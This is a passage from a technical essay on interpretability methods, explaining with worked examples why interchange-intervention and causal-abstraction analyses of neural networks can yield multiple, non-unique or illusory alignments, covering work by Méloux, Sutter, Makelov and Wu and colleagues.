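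This exposes a contradiction in the list of 12 alignments. Formula 3 computes the result of formula 2 and then checks "A or B" a second time. One of its alignments puts this second check in the third neuron, where formula 1 also has an alignment for "A or B". If we exchange the third neuron with 00 as the base and 01 as the source, formula 1 gives 1, because "A or B" becomes true and "A and B" is false. Formula 3 gives 0, because its second check also becomes true but the result of formula 2 was computed from the base and is still 0.

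The network gives only one output for this exchange, so the two alignments can't both have an IIA of 1 under the paper's definition. Either the program ran a weaker test than the one defined, or the list contains an error. If the same program produced the other counts, some of those alignments may not be perfect either. The exact counts are therefore less reliable, but the handmade examples still show directly that small networks can have several alignments.

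Formulas 1 and 3 agree if "A or B" in formula 1 corresponds to the first and third neurons together. Exchanging both neurons replaces both copies of "A or B" in formula 3, so the two formulas predict the same output for every pair. Formula 3 then refines formula 1 by adding a claim about what each neuron does separately. Alpaca's two candidates with boundary checks are related in a similar way.

Before treating two fitting algorithms as evidence of ambiguity, one has to compare their variables. If one algorithm is a rewrite of the other, both describe the same interventions in different symbols, and there is no need to choose between them. If one refines the other, its extra detail can be right or wrong, and exchanging the finer parts will test it. The ambiguity is serious when the algorithms are rivals, meaning that their accounts of the intermediate steps cannot be combined by renaming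 values or adding detail.

Two such competing formulas compute XOR. The first combines "A or B" with "A and B", and the second is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". In each cell below, the first number is the first formula's output after exchanging the value of "A or B", and the second number is the second formula's output after exchanging the value of "A and not B".

| Base (A, B) | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
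|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

For base 00 and source 01, "A or B" becomes true and the first formula outputs 1. "A and not B" is false for both inputs, so the second formula still outputs 0. The two formulas' predictions differ for six of the 16 pairs. A subspace that aligns perfectly with "A or B" therefore scores 10 out of 16 for "A and not B", worse than the 11 a subspace with no effect would get.

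The two variables need different subspaces unless the researcher leaves those six of the 16 pairs out of the test.

### Two rivals in one layer

*Paper Spotlight* provides a network in which this happens. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, sets the weights of an XOR network by hand. Its hidden layer has three neurons, which hold A, B and "A and B" almost exactly, and it outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ exceeds one half. In the post, two imaginary students explain the network to their professor. They split the same sum in different ways:

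$$h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 = (h_1 - h_3) + (h_2 - h_3) = (h_1 + h_2 - h_3) - h_3.$$

The first student, Alice, points out that $h_1 - h_3$ is 1 exactly when "A and not B" is true, and $h_2 - h_3$ is 1 exactly when "B and not A" is true. The output is 1 when either is true. The second student, Bob, reads $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ as "A or B" and $h_3$ as "A and B", so the output is 1 when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.

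The post reads these values off the activations without intervening, but the network is simple enough to test both accounts by calculation, using the ordinary exchange along a line. The line for "A and not B" has direction (1, 0, −1), and the line for "A or B" has direction (1, 1, −1).

On base 00 all three activations are 0, and on source 01 they are (0, 1, 0). The difference has no component along Alice's line, so the exchange changes nothing and the network outputs 0. Along Bob's line, the exchange moves the activations to (0.33, 0.33, −0.33). The sum is then 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.33, and the network outputs 1. Each output matches that student's formula. The same holds for the remaining pairs, so both lines have an IIA of 1, although they are only 35° apart.

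Each student's second variable can be assigned to the plane perpendicular to the line. Exchanging the plane has the same effect as exchanging the line with base and source reversed, as with the perpendicular lines in the previous section. For Alice, the result combines "A and not B" from the base with "B and not A" from the source, as her formula requires. Both of her variables therefore align perfectly, as do both of Bob's.

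Exchanging the line and the plane together doesn't distinguish the two algorithms either. If the line's contents come from one input and the plane's from another, none of the base input's activations remain in the layer, and the result is the same as an exchange that the formula has already passed. So both algorithms pass every interchange intervention that their own variables allow on these four inputs.

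An exhaustive search over groups of neurons, like the one Méloux and colleagues ran, would find Bob's formula and reject Alice's. Bob's formula also fits whole neurons, with "A or B" in $h_1$ and $h_2$ together and "A and B" in $h_3$. But for "A and not B", which Alice's formula uses, each of the seven possible groups fails on at least one pair.

The search is exhaustive only over groups of neurons. In the network with 12 alignments, all four formulas use only "A or B" and "A and B" as basic gates. This does not rule out Alice's formula, which DAS might still find along other directions. The published counts can therefore be too low, because they leave out most subspaces, as well as too high, because they include rewrites.

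*Paper Spotlight* concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective, but the example supports a narrower conclusion. Both students can agree on a more detailed description, in which the network stores A, B and "A and B", and subtracts twice the third from the sum of the first two. Each student's variables are combinations of these three quantities. The network determines these quantities and the effect of changing each one, but not which combinations to treat as units.

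### What changes in larger networks

Logic gates with two inputs are an unusually weak test, because there are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs and each output is a single 0 or 1. A task with thousands of inputs gives a wrong alignment many more chances to fail, as the extra input values did in the previous section's toy network. But a larger network has many more neurons and directions where an alignment might succeed. We can't tell from the small-network results which effect is stronger.

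Méloux and colleagues found fewer alignments for each gate in networks that computed several gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which performs a huge number of tasks with the same neurons, also has fewer alignments for each task. But their networks had three neurons per layer and computed at most six gates, and the decrease had levelled off by four gates. The number of alignments also grew rapidly with width, and language models have thousands of activations per token.

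One follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, trains small networks on logical tasks under varying conditions and counts the circuits that reproduce each network's behaviour. It confirms the effect of width, finding significantly more such circuits in networks with wider hidden layers. Methods that encourage a network to use few connections or separate directions were only weakly associated with a unique circuit, so making a network sparse is not a dependable way to get a single explanation.

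Task complexity was a stronger predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits increased. A search can therefore count many circuits in a network that has only one route from input to output, if many of them are that route with different extra parts. Alignments found in successive layers may likewise belong to a single route.

Méloux and colleagues also counted circuits in a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 784-pixel images. Its first two hidden layers have 128 neurons each, and the next three have three neurons each. They could search only the narrow final part, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. The ambiguity therefore remains with a harder task and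 a bigger network, although all the circuits they counted are in a part about as small as the gate networks.

No comparable count of alignments seems to exist for a larger network. A single layer of 16 neurons has 65,535 possible groups of neurons, so a formula with two gates can be placed in more than four billion ways. The evidence from language models comes from comparing a handful of learned subspaces, such as those from the repeated DAS runs on arithmetic. Those runs can show that other alignments exist, but not how many.

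Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that anyone who relies on this should demonstrate it. This is reasonable, since nothing in the search methods would make a match unique in a large network. Claims that the ambiguity gets worse at scale need evidence too. The median of 3,700 comes from networks with ten hidden neurons and four possible inputs, and extrapolating it to a language model would be as speculative as assuming that it falls to one.

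## Can any algorithm be fitted to any network?

Most of the searches described so far looked for variables in whole neurons or along straight directions. But causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any invertible function of the activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if every such map is accepted, then under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task.

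### Building a perfect map by hand

XOR is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that a network computes XOR and that one of its layers has two neurons, with a different pair of activations for each of the four inputs. The candidate algorithm stores "A or B" in a variable and outputs 1 if this variable is true and "A and B" is false. We can build a map for the variable in four steps:

1. Give the activation vectors for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 the new coordinates (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Either coordinate alone now identifies the input.
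2. Assign the first coordinate to "A or B". Exchanging it with 00 as the base and 11 as the source gives (3, 0).
3. No input has the coordinates (3, 0), so we are free to choose which activations they stand for. The algorithm outputs 1 for this pair, so we pick an unused activation vector from which the later layers produce a 1.
4. Do the same for the other 11 pairs in which the base and the source differ.

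If the base and the source are the same, the exchange changes nothing, and the network gives the right answer because it solves XOR. The IIA is therefore 1. The map must also be defined on the remaining activation vectors, but no exchange produces them, so any definition that keeps the map invertible works.

This map is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs, and we chose each entry to produce the algorithm's answer. To fit the other formula, "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", we assign the first coordinate to "A and not B" and choose entries that produce that formula's answers. The two formulas give different answers for six pairs, so we replace the activation vectors in those six entries and can keep the rest.

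Both maps give the same coordinates to the four vectors that real inputs produce. They differ only on activations that never occur in normal operation. We picked those activations ourselves, so the perfect score is not evidence for either formula.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues extend this construction to any number of inputs, layers and variables. They make five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ended. Texts are countable, and so are digital images.
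2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation vector in that layer makes the later layers give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
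5. The network solves the task.

The proof works through the network from input to output. If a layer holds none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves its activations unchanged. Otherwise, one lists every activation vector that could arrive at the layer, from any input and after any exchanges in earlier layers. The map then gives each vector new coordinates, chosen so that no two vectors share a value in any coordinate. The coordinate assigned to a variable therefore determines that variable's value, and the spare coordinates still determine everything the algorithm computed earlier.

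Exchanges in this layer create new combinations of coordinates. We assign each new combination to an unused activation vector from which the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. The network now matches the algorithm for all exchanges up to this layer, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

The construction never runs out of vectors, because a countable set of inputs allows only countably many exchanges, and uncountably many vectors are available for each answer. If one activation vector clearly produces an answer, all vectors close enough to it produce the same answer, and there are uncountably many of these because activations are real-valued.

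Some networks break the assumptions. The hidden layer of the handmade XOR network from the first section merges the inputs 01 and 10, so even a non-linear map could not recover "A and not B" from it. A language model's final layer can also be so narrow that some words in its vocabulary can never be the most probable, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is unlikely to matter in practice. They prove that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, satisfy the assumption about lost information with probability 1 when their weights are random. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which a computer only approximates.

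The construction can match the algorithm on most pairs even when the last assumption is false. Suppose the XOR network always answers 0, but some other activations would make its later layers answer 1. The same construction still matches the algorithm on 14 of the 16 pairs: all 12 with different inputs, and the two that combine 00 or 11 with itself. With 1,000 inputs, only one ordered pair in 1,000 has the same base and source, so a network that cannot do the task at all could have an IIA of at least 0.999.

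Proving that a map exists does not establish that gradient descent would find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it depends on perfect information about the network and every input. They therefore also trained maps and tested them on new pairs.

### Hierarchical equality with more flexible maps

They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable must occupy a group of neurons. The linear map is the rotation used in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, which splits the activation vector into two parts and repeatedly adds a learned function of one part to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes the map. Adding layers or neurons makes this map more flexible.

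Using rotations, Sutter and colleagues found much the same pattern in hierarchical equality as Geiger and colleagues had. IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm with two results and for the one with only the left result. When they used a reversible network of ten layers instead of rotations, the drop disappeared, and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Inferring from the drop that the network merges the two results before the third layer therefore requires the assumption that the variables have to lie in linear subspaces.

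*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how a map can restore a variable in such a layer. Suppose the layer holds only the left result $L$ and the finished answer $Y$, each as 0 or 1. The layer no longer holds the right result $R$, but $R$ is 1 exactly when $L$ and $Y$ are equal. A non-linear map can therefore compute $R$ from $L$ and $Y$, and have $L$ and $R$ as its coordinates.

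Suppose the base has $L = 1$ and $R = 0$, and the source has $L = 0$ and $R = 1$. The answer is 0 for both. Replacing the base's $L$ with the source's gives $L = 0$ and $R = 0$. When the map translates this back, $Y$ becomes 1 because $L$ and $R$ are now equal. The later layers read $Y$ and output "true", as the algorithm requires.

No linear map can do this. The stored numbers $(L, Y)$ are (1, 0) for the base and (0, 0) for the source, a difference of (−1, 0), and $Y$ has to rise from 0 to 1. If both results are instead true in the base and false in the source, the stored numbers are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The difference is the same, but $Y$ now has to fall from 1 to 0. A linear exchange adds the same vector whenever the difference is the same, so it fails in at least one of the two cases. The non-linear map succeeds because it computes the comparison itself, once to obtain $R$ and again to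 translate back.

The formal theory permits this redescription of the layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that any invertible function gives an exact transformation between the old variables and the new ones, provided that one also accepts the corresponding new interventions. They therefore treat which maps to allow as a separate question, which philosophers had already encountered in "triviality arguments" about what it takes for a physical system to compute.

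### Networks that have learned nothing

If the reversible network does part of the computation, it should also succeed when the network under study has not learned the task. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights. On the hierarchical equality task, their most flexible map scored over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network, compared with about 50% by chance. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training progressed.

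Sutter and colleagues also ran a test in which the right algorithm was known. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the first and middle pairs both match or if the middle and last pairs both match. One algorithm checks these two conditions separately and joins the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does, then requires both. They trained one network until exchanges of neurons in its second layer matched the first algorithm, and trained another in the same way for the second algorithm.

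With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored perfectly in the second layer, while its rival scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With a reversible network as the map, the rival also scored almost perfectly. Yet the two conjunctions do not determine the rival's variables, because if neither outer pair matches, both conjunctions are false whether or not the middle pair matches. The map must have used other information about the objects in that layer.

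The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but the training had made this easier by placing the variables in groups of neurons, which are linear subspaces. If a network encoded its variables in some other way, linear maps might not identify the right algorithm.

The language model experiments used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes with saved copies from many stages of training. The task is indirect object identification. A prompt introduces two people, such as Anna and Ben, and then mentions that Ben gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Anna". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with the value from a source prompt where the first person is the giver should change the answer from "Anna" to "Ben".

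The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but those with 31 and 70 million never do. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found alignments for all four sizes, and the alignments were perfect when the models still had their random initial weights. In the two smaller models, IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the rest of the information harder for the map to extract.

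The largest of the four models begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including the start. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and a linear map came close to it only in the fully trained model.

A random model cannot have an algorithm for finding the recipient of a gift. But it retains the information in the sentence, and each name has some activations that make the model produce it. The reversible network learned to connect that information to those activations. With the smallest random model, the reversible network's loss hardly moved for about 2,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly, as sometimes happens when a network learns a new rule.

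These maps also worked on sentences absent from their training data, so they were not literal lookup tables. This makes the result more worrying than the theorem alone, because an ordinary test set would be enough to detect flexible maps that succeeded only by memorising pairs.

### Where the flexible maps failed

The third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed at an IIA of around 50% with all three kinds of map. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too. To check whether the network loses the necessary information, Sutter and colleagues computed the activations for 1,280,000 random inputs. They found no two inputs with the same activations, and repeated the check with ten random seeds.

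The map itself, a reversible network, was the more likely obstacle. When trained on only 1,000 pairs, it scored over 99% on those pairs. When trained on 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training pairs. It could memorize the small set but not the large one, and it did not learn a rule that would have made memorization unnecessary.

The distances between activation vectors may explain why the rule is hard to find. The table gives the smallest distance found between the vectors for two inputs that share both their left and right results, and between the vectors for two inputs that differ in at least one.

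| Location | Same results | Different results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 19 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 27 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 45 |

The network moves inputs with the same results very close together, without quite merging them. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the left result's subspace and concluded that the network had kept the result and dropped the objects. That conclusion needs qualifying, because traces of the objects remain in every layer. But a map has to magnify tiny differences to recover this information, and it is doubtful that the later layers respond to such differences at all. The original conclusion is therefore still plausible as a claim about what the network uses.

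In the language model experiments, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps no longer aligned the random 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still had a perfect IIA on the new names, and the linear map had a reasonably high one. The main text of their paper describes the failure as general, but the detailed results show it only for the random model.

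The test with new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the original test could not do. Held-out data can in this way reveal when a map is performing the computation attributed to the network. The map for the random model had learned something that depended on particular names, whereas the map for the trained model could use something that works for any name, presumably because the model had learned to track who gives and who receives.

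Linear maps also followed the model's real skill more closely. Their IIA rose roughly when the model with 410 million parameters learned the task, while the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. However, the linear maps' IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy in Wu and colleagues' search in Alpaca.

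### The dilemma and its precedent

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, so a low score does not rule the algorithm out. If they allow every map, even a perfect score is no evidence for the algorithm. They can allow maps of intermediate complexity, but nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity.

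The choice of map can reverse a conclusion. A researcher using a linear map would conclude that the random Pythia model does not run the algorithm for indirect object identification, while one using an eight-layer map would conclude that it does. We know the first conclusion is right in this case because the model cannot do the task. For a trained model that can do its task, either conclusion could be right.

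Researchers who use probes had the same argument some years earlier. A probe can be a simple linear classifier or a large network. If the activations retain all the information in the input, a large enough probe can recover any property of the input, including properties that the network never computes. For example, it could compute the sum of two numbers from activations that only record the numbers themselves. High accuracy might then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. But a simple probe could miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

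Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate. John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe can memorise. One way to do this is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels and measure how well it does. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy and complexity together to show the trade-off. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how compactly a probe and its errors could be described. Another group used unsupervised probes, which need no labels. None of these settled the question, because each still depends on a judgement about what a reasonable probe is.

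Interventions were supposed to improve on probes by testing whether the network uses the information a probe finds. They lose much of this advantage when the map is unrestricted, because the map can read any property from the activations and then write in whatever produces the required answer. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's control for probes to causal abstraction. Such a control could detect a map that fits arbitrary targets as easily as it fits the candidate algorithm. However, a map may also fit the algorithm better than arbitrary targets just because the algorithm's rule is easier to learn.

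### Do networks encode variables linearly?

One way to resolve the dilemma would be to find out how networks encode their variables and allow only maps that fit that encoding. If the linear representation hypothesis were true, researchers could use only linear maps without missing anything.

Linear maps are a reasonable place to start. A neuron typically works with a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so a later layer can extract information along a direction in a single step. A variable that lies on a complicated curve needs more processing before the network can use it. Linear methods have also been productive. Sutter and colleagues point to a large literature on erasing concepts from activations, reading concepts out of them and splitting them into separate features, all of which assumes linear encoding. In their experiments, linear maps also distinguished the built-in algorithm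 from its rival.

But success with linear methods is weak evidence that everything is linear, because these methods can only find linear encodings. Networks compute non-linear functions, so they don't have to store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues also cite several studies that found other forms of encoding. Jennifer White and colleagues recovered sentence structure from language models better with a non-linear probe than with a linear one that had the same number of parameters. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, store it in a fundamentally non-linear way. Other researchers found that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

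These findings don't all count equally against linear maps. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so exchanging the whole plane replaces one day with another, however the days are arranged within it. The eight-dimensional subspaces that Feucht and colleagues found for months and weekdays work this way, although both quantities are cyclic. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, whom Sutter and colleagues also cite, argue that the hypothesis was always about features combining by addition and scaling, which allows a feature to have several dimensions rather than a single direction.

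The linear restriction does rule out a variable that cannot be exchanged without disturbing something else in the same subspace. The layer that holds only $L$ and $Y$ is one example, because changing the left result while keeping the right one means changing $Y$ in a way that depends on its current value. Stored sequences may be another, if several elements share the same directions. The question therefore has to be answered separately for each variable, as Sutter and colleagues recommend. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe the variable is linear. In other cases, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

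### Linear maps can invent variables too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakens the case for linear maps as a safe default. It shows that a linear map can also produce a variable that the network does not have. The map needs one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output. These directions can be unrelated in the network's own computation, but the map joins them, so that a difference along the first causes a change along the second.

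Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to the number of the subject ("the key is", "the keys are"). They add a neuron that records the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and give it no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a suitable map now makes it look as if the model treats feminine subjects as requiring plural verbs.

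Let the activations be $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the gender neuron and the verb is plural if $n$ is positive. If all the subjects are singular, with $n = -1$, "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). An invertible linear map allows exchanges of the form

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + w\,\big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big), \qquad v \cdot w = 1,$$

which measure the difference between the inputs along $v$ and change the activations along $w$. Choose $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the difference is (2, 0), so the exchange adds (2, 2) and gives (1, 1). Now $n$ is positive, and the model writes "are".

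A rotation has to use the same direction for both purposes. The best direction here is the 45° line, which moves the activations to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3 instead, the 45° line would raise $n$ to 2, and ordinary DAS could also find the false variable.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues give a general condition under which an invertible linear map can join two directions like this. Let $a$ be the change along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the separating one. The map works if some $a$ satisfies

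$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < a < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

The left side ensures that the change is large enough. Inputs from different groups are at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart along the separating direction, and the exchange may have to move an activation vector from as far as $\varepsilon_{\max}$ on one side of zero to beyond the steering threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ on the other. The right side keeps the change small enough that exchanging two inputs from the same group, which can differ by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, does not close the gap $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ between the activations and the threshold. The condition is therefore easy to meet when inputs form tight, well-separated groups, as they often do in trained networks. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers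 rotations.

The test in real models used a slightly more general map than a rotation. It first rotates the activations, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates and exchanges one of them. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, with a much stronger effect than a rotation had. English grammar has no such rule, and the match cannot be complete, because when a prompt about a woman serves as both base and source, nothing changes and the model produces its usual singular verb. But the exchange did shift the odds between singular and plural verbs in the direction that the false rule requires.

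The other experiment concerns the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed and that *MIB* includes. Rotations had revealed only faint signs of it in Llama-3.1, but the slightly more flexible map controlled it much better. By the usual standard, this would suggest that the model has a carry variable that a rotation is too rigid to isolate.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked at the two coordinates in layer 20, where the effect was strongest. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and moving the activations along the perpendicular diagonal raised or lowered the model's answer by ten. When they fitted the same kind of map to number agreement, the direction that separated the prompts also had a component that changed the verb, and each prompt already lay in the region that matched its own output. The two directions for the carry were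 not connected in this way.

They then removed both coordinates from the activations and had the model complete the sums. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same after removing two random directions. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof that Llama-3.1 makes little use of the subspace. The result also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, which could exist elsewhere or in a non-linear form. But exchanging activations in this subspace can change the answer by ten, as the algorithm predicts, even though the model adds almost equally well without the subspace.

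## Does a perfect score show that the network itself uses the subspace?

The carry subspace in Llama-3.1 could change the model's answers even though the model hardly needed it, because the map joined two unrelated directions. Swapping activations along a single line can also join unrelated directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens and called the result an interpretability illusion.

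### An unused copy and a silent neuron

The toy network has activations $(v, v, 0)$ and outputs the sign of $h_1 + 3h_3$, so $h_1$ alone normally determines the answer. The second neuron is a disconnected direction, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The third is a dormant direction, meaning that it would affect the output if it varied, but it stays at zero on natural activations.

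Exchanging $h_2$ or $h_3$ by itself never changes the answer. Now take the line halfway between them, $u = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with −1 as the base and 1 as the source. The activations differ by (2, 2, 0), which has the component $\sqrt{2}$ along $u$. The exchange therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,u = (0, 1, 1)$:

$$(-1, -1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (-1, 0, 1), \qquad h_1 + 3h_3 = -1 + 3 = 2.$$

The output changes to 1, as the algorithm requires, although $h_1$ keeps its base value. With the inputs reversed, the exchange gives (1, 0, −1) and the output changes to −1. The line has an IIA of 1. The two inputs give different values along it because of its $h_2$ component, and exchanging those values changes the output because of its $h_3$ component.

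Exchanging $h_2$ and $h_3$ together gives (−1, 1, 0), which leaves the answer at −1. The plane therefore fails the test, although it contains a line that passes. Exchanging the component along $u$ raises $h_1 + 3h_3$ by 3, and exchanging the component along the perpendicular line in the plane, $(0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 3. Exchanging the whole plane does both, so the changes cancel.

Makelov and colleagues prove that such a line has the largest effect when it combines the two directions in equal parts, but unequal parts can match the algorithm even more closely. The exchange along (0, 0.93, 0.36) makes $h_1 + 3h_3$ equal to the source's $v$ for any base and source. Adding inputs and comparing probabilities ruled out most of the lines between $h_1$ and $h_2$, but would not rule out this one.

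### Name prediction in GPT-2

To find out whether this happens in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification, the task from the Pythia experiments, in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced much of the computation. Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, write a signal at the last token in layers 7 and 8. This signal encodes whether the giver, whose name appears twice, was the first or second person mentioned. Heads in later layers use it to copy the other name.

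The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. An MLP expands the running vector of activations, here 768 numbers, into a larger set of hidden neurons, here 3,072. A matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ then turns these back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the running vector. The earlier work found that this MLP contributes little to the task. But its hidden neurons have many disconnected directions, because changes within a subspace of at least 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions don't affect the output of $W_{\text{out}}$.

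Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the MLP's hidden neurons and once in the running vector after layer 8. The names, objects, places and template in the test sentences were absent from the training data. Base and source differed only in the order of the first two names, so the exchange should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how often the model predicted the wrong name after the exchange and how much the gap between the right and wrong names' scores shrank. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed.

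| What they exchanged | Reduction of the gap | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Exchanging only the learned direction in the MLP closed almost half of the gap, while exchanging the whole MLP widened it slightly. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero, eliminated most of the effect. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the theory predicts, and the disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much better than the other part. In the running vector, removing the disconnected part made little difference.

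The MLP might still store the name order in two places whose effects cancel, like the two perpendicular lines in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues concede that their data are consistent with this, but they consider it unlikely, partly because of an experiment on an MLP with random weights. They ran DAS on its hidden neurons and added the change caused by each exchange to the output of the real MLP. The resulting direction reduced the gap by more than the direction in the trained MLP did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the success must come from its position in the model, where it receives activations that vary with the name order and can write to the running vector before the later heads read it. Makelov and colleagues expect every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a direction.

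### Recalling and editing facts

The second experiment used GPT2-XL, a larger model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Exchanging activations with "The Colosseum is in" along a learned direction in an MLP often changed the answer to "Rome", whereas the exchange in the name task had rarely changed the model's final answer. The effect in GPT2-XL disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction, and exchanging all of the MLP's activations barely changed the gap between the two answers.

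Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a small change to $W_{\text{out}}$. They approximated ROME's edits with interventions on single directions and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part, every intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can create a new route to the answer without changing the place where the model looks it up, which could explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME also succeeds in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

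### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They understand the definition to mean that a direction is illusory if its effect shrinks greatly when its disconnected part is removed, and they argue that this would also make good explanations count as illusory.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But changing the activations by (0, −1, 2) leaves the output the same, and the $h_3$ direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component along that change. Removing this component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that exchanging activations along what remains keeps only 20% of the effect.

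The calculation depends on leaving the remainder at a length of 0.45. An exchange along a line uses a direction of length 1, and the remainder has the full effect when rescaled to that length. A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, which is wrong for this example. The test also cannot distinguish $h_3$ from the supposedly illusory line $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is a single number, so removing every disconnected direction from the layer leaves only one line, which is the same whichever of the two we start from.

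The test can separate $u$ from $h_1$ if the neurons belong to different components. In the network with activations $(v, v, 0)$, suppose $h_1$ represents the running vector and $h_2$ and $h_3$ represent an MLP. Within the MLP, removing the disconnected part of $u$ leaves $h_3$. Since $h_3$ is always 0, exchanging it alone does nothing, and $u$ fails. The running vector's only neuron, $h_1$, passes. Makelov and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2's MLP in this way.

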